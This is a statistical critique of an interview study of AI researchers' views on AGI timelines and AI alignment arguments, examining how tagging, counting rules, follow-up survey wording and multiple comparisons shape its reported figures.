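The team described the tagging as "somewhat haphazard". They based the tags on common themes in the answers, and Gates did not systematically check Huang's work.

Neither tagger was blinded to information that could sway their judgment, and Gates had conducted every interview. A tagger who has just read someone dismissing AGI may interpret that person's vague reply about alignment as a rejection too. This would make the two answers look more closely related than they are, and the team did report that people who expect AGI more often accept the alignment argument.

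A second coder, working independently, would show how much the tags depend on who assigns them. Raw agreement between two coders is misleading, because some of it is luck. If each coder called 58% of people "valid" at random, they would still agree about 51% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

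If two coders agreed on 80 of 95 people, or 84%, they would be only about two thirds of the way from the agreement expected by chance to perfect agreement. The team gave no agreement figure when it described the tagging and its weaknesses, and Gates's companion write-up, *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, doesn't include one either.

Two partial checks suggest that a second reading would have changed some results. Gates went back over the questions about whether people had heard of AI safety and AI alignment, and gave each person a yes or a no. Huang's tags had recorded an answer about AI safety for 87 people, and Gates's second pass recorded one for 96.

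The team also determined each person's area of AI twice, once from the interview and once from websites and Google Scholar profiles. The two classifications did not match well. More than twice as many people counted as deep learning researchers under the online classification as under the interview one. The share of deep learning researchers who rejected the alignment argument was 55% using the interview classification and 35% using the online one.

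Some tags are more reliable than others. The most common objection to the alignment argument was that the problem would be solved in the normal course of AI development, but the team warned that this tag covered very different answers. Other tags recorded things that interviewees happened to bring up. For example, 17 people said that misuse of AI was a bigger problem than misalignment, but the other 80 did not necessarily disagree.

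### Who counts as accepting an argument

Many interviewees said both that an argument was valid and that it was not. To compare groups, Shermohammed had to put each person in one category, and chose the "ever said valid" rule, which counts anyone who ever called an argument valid as finding it valid.

| | Alignment question | Instrumental incentives question |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded answer | 95 | 91 |
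| Said "valid" at some point | 55 (58%) | 55 (60%) |
| Said "invalid" at some point | 58 (61%) | 51 (56%) |
| Never said "valid" | 40 | 36 |
| Said both | At least 18 | At least 15 |
| Said only "valid" | At most 37 (39%) | At most 40 (44%) |

The last two rows follow from the others. On the alignment question, 55 people said "valid", 40 never did, and 58 said "invalid". At most 40 of those 58 never said "valid", so at least 18 people said both. That leaves at most 37 who said only "valid". The true number could be lower, because some of the 40 may have given an answer that was neither.

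An "ever said invalid" rule would have been just as easy to apply. With the same transcripts and tags, the result would have been 61% rejection of the alignment argument instead of 58% acceptance. In its written summary, the team avoids this problem by accurately describing interviewees as "pretty split", but the summary's correlations and comparisons between fields still depend on which rule is used.

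The rule also ignores the order in which people gave their answers. Someone who agreed at first and then thought of a fatal objection counts the same as someone who objected until Gates argued back. Tagging the first and last answers to each question separately would have distinguished these cases and shown how often, and in which direction, people changed their minds during the discussion.

A slightly stricter tagger applying the same rule could have turned the majority into a minority. If eight of the 55 people had received a different tag on the alignment question, the share accepting the argument would have fallen from 58% to 49%. Some answers were unclear enough to be tagged either way, such as one on March 24 that instrumental incentives depended very much on the goal.

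Gates preferred a stricter measure that counts people only if they accepted both arguments. Of the 68 interviewees in academia with an answer to both questions, 44% accepted both. A single careless tag of "valid" matters less under this measure, though each half still uses the "ever said valid" rule.

### When AGI will arrive

The published summary reports that 75% of interviewees expected AGI eventually and 22% expected it never to arrive, but it counted the two groups differently. The 75% are the 73 people who said at some point in the interview that AGI would come, including nine who also said it would not. The 22% are the 21 people who said only that it would not.

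| What the interviewee said | People | Share of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Only that AGI will come | 64 | 66% |
| Both that it will and that it won't | 9 | 9% |
| Only that it won't | 21 | 22% |
| Neither | 3 | 3% |

If the rule for "will" had also applied to "won't", the second published figure would have been 31%, since 30 people said at some point that AGI would never come. Nine people said both. In the transcripts that the team checked, "never" came first, so counting these nine among those who expect AGI may well reflect their final view.

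Among the people who expected AGI, the summary gives 32% for within 50 years, 40% for 50 to 200 years, 18% for more than 200 years and 28% for a very wide range. These add up to 118%, because some people gave more than one answer. The team published every combination of tags, so it is possible to rebuild the figures:

| Time range | People who gave it | Share of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 23 | 32% |
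| 50 to 200 years | 29 | 40% |
| More than 200 years | 13 | 18% |
| Very wide range | 20 | 28% |
| Total | 85 | 118% |

The percentages fit a total of 72 people rather than 73, so one person who expected AGI apparently gave no time range. Eleven of the 72 gave two ranges and one gave three, which makes 85 answers. Most of the people who gave more than one range combined a very wide range with a narrower one.

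Of all 97 interviewees, 23 (24%) said at some point that they expected AGI within 50 years, so the 32% in the first row does not mean that 32% of AI researchers expect it.

For some comparisons, Shermohammed needed one time range per person. Shermohammed put anyone who had ever given a very wide range in that category, and gave everyone else the soonest range they had mentioned. Using the latest range instead would move only two people, so this choice does little to exaggerate how soon researchers expected AGI. Counting the nine people who also said "never" among those with a date matters more.

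### Who would work on alignment

Among interviewees who accepted the alignment argument, the percentage who also wanted to work on the problem depends on how one counts those Gates never asked.

| | Accepted the alignment argument | The other 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Already working on alignment | 3 | 0 |
| Potentially interested | 9 | 4 |
| Said no | 25 | 9 |
| No usable answer | 18 | 27 |
| Interested or already working, out of everyone | 12 of 55 (22%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
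| Interested or already working, out of those with an answer | 12 of 37 (32%) | 4 of 13 (31%) |

When everyone is counted, people who accepted the argument were about twice as likely to be interested as those who didn't. The difference disappears when only people with an answer are counted. If the three people who already worked on alignment are also left out, the difference reverses slightly, with 26% of those who accepted the argument interested, compared with 31% of those who didn't.

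Neither calculation is right. The first counts people Gates never asked as having said no. The second assumes that the people Gates skipped would have answered like those who were asked, which is unlikely, because Gates tended to skip people who had rejected the arguments. If all 27 people without an answer in the right-hand column had said no, and the 18 in the left-hand column had answered like the rest of their group, the shares would be 32% and 10%.

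In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates concluded that willingness to do alignment work was not really related to sympathy for the arguments, but added that the relationship probably would have been somewhat stronger if they had asked everyone. That caveat deserves more weight than Gates gave it, because the smaller group had only 13 answers, and one changed answer would move its percentage by almost eight points. There are too few answers to show whether the two are related.

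### Five months later

On July 29, 2022, Gates emailed three yes-or-no questions to the participants in the 86 interviews. Gates did not email the other 11 interviewees, who had already agreed to share their transcripts, so nothing is known about how the interview affected them later. *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* reports that 82 people replied to the email or a reminder.

| Question | Yes, out of 82 |
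|---|---|
| May Gates publish your anonymized transcript? | 72 (88%) |
| Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs? | 42 (51%) |
| Did the interview cause you to take any new actions in your work? | 12 (15%) |

The four people who did not reply make little difference to the result. Depending on what they would have said, between 49% and 53% of the 86 would have reported a lasting effect.

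The bigger difficulty is that a "yes" is ambiguous, because the question about beliefs did not ask which beliefs had changed or in which direction. Of the 47 respondents who had accepted the alignment argument, 21 (45%) reported a lasting effect, as did 21 of the other 35 (60%). So a "yes" does not necessarily mean that Gates had persuaded the respondent. A skeptic might have answered yes because the discussion was interesting or gave them better reasons for disagreeing.

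Gates acknowledged that it was hard to know what the effects and actions were, but was somewhat reassured by the comments people added to their replies. Many of the comments about beliefs seemed to describe something meaningful. Some people who reported no new actions mentioned projects or decisions, which suggests that they understood the question.

The 12 reports of new actions show no clear pattern. Nine came from people who had accepted the alignment argument, but only five from people who had accepted the instrumental incentives argument. None came from the 13 people who had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview.

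That last result is awkward for a project that hoped to bring people into the field, but it is weak evidence. Only 11 of the 13 interested respondents answered the question about actions, and none reported a new one, compared with seven of the 28 who had said no to alignment work. If interest made no difference, the chance that all seven would be in the larger group is about 8%. The interested respondents may have expressed interest out of politeness, or may have needed longer than five months to start something new. The actions that others took may have had nothing to do with alignment research.

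The interviewer asked all three questions in an email that also requested a favor. The replies were not anonymous, and respondents may have felt it was a little rude to say the conversation had meant nothing. People are also poor judges of what changed their own thinking, especially during a spring when several striking AI models came out. The replies show only that about half of the respondents credited the interview with some effect, and that far fewer said it had changed what they did at work.

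Gates could have measured the effect of the interviews better with a comparison group, by randomly postponing half of the interviews until August and sending everyone the same written questions about alignment in July. Any difference between the halves, beyond chance, would then be due to the interview. But with 43 people in each half, the margin of error on a difference in percentages would be about 21 points, so the design could have detected only a large effect.

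### Two correlations

The team also used Spearman's rho to look for characteristics that go together. This statistic compares how people rank on two measures and runs from −1 (exactly opposite rankings) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (the same ranking).

Among 67 academics, accepting both arguments correlated with the rank of the person's university (rho = −0.37). The best university has rank 1, so the negative correlation means people at better-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments. The p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were no real relationship, was 0.002.

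The correlation with university rank would be good evidence if it were the only one the team had tested, but the row numbers in the team's tables imply that it tested 372, comparing 12 measures of people's views, knowledge and reactions with 31 personal characteristics. With a threshold of 0.05, about 19 of them should pass by chance even if none of the relationships are real. The team found 17. When it repeated the exercise using the fields from people's online profiles, it found 26, compared with about 18 expected by chance, so that set probably contains some real relationships. A search through 372 correlations with no real relationships would turn up an average of about 0.7 as strong as the one with university rank, so finding one is not surprising.

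The result still has some support, because rank correlated in the same direction with each of the three underlying answers: −0.27 with expecting AGI, −0.28 with accepting the alignment argument and −0.24 with accepting instrumental incentives. But these answers are related to one another and came from the same conversations, so they are not three independent confirmations. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* overstates the finding by presenting it as one about "top researchers". The ranking is of whole universities, not computer science departments or individuals, and many of these academics were students.

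The statistical evidence for the other correlation is stronger. Among 50 people, those who said at the end of the interview that they had changed their mind were more likely to report a lasting effect months later (rho = 0.49, p = 0.0004). The nine main measures form only 36 pairs, so chance alone would produce about 0.01 correlations this strong on average.

Gates asked the same people nearly the same question twice, and called the relationship between the answers "a bit circular". Someone who likes to be agreeable would say yes both times. The coding also strengthened the relationship, because Shermohammed counted ambiguous answers about changing one's mind as "no", and almost nobody who gave an ambiguous answer reported a lasting effect. Gates recommended the question about changing one's mind as a quick test of whether a conversation has made an impression. It may work for that, since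 it does seem to predict what people will report later, but it cannot show that their beliefs changed.

### Why the team published anyway

The team acknowledged two large weaknesses, the uneven questioning and the tagging, and wrote that it would not be fair to call its correlations significant after making so many comparisons. The error bars in its charts show one standard error, so they are about half as wide as the usual 95% margin. For the 58% who accepted the alignment argument, one standard error is about 5 percentage points either way.

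Gates was blunter about the breakdown by field, writing in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* that "I don't trust most of it". They still used it to plan their outreach. That is defensible when the alternative is choosing whom to email with no information, but a claim about the field requires much stronger evidence.

Gates spent more than 40 hours working through how the answers related, then gave up on editing the full reasoning for publication. Gates released the conclusions with a shortened appendix and offered the rest to anyone who asked. In *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub*, they described "making up scrappy processes with no external review" as a recurring theme at the organization. The team thought there was still much to learn from the numbers. For someone about to talk to AI researchers, a rough idea of the common objections was probably more useful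 than a polished paper a year later.

The team also invited others to tag the transcripts more systematically. *Interviews* links to the 83 public transcripts and to a file of sample quotes with their tags. Two people could each label the public answers to the alignment question, without seeing Huang's tags or the rest of the conversation, and calculate how often they agree.
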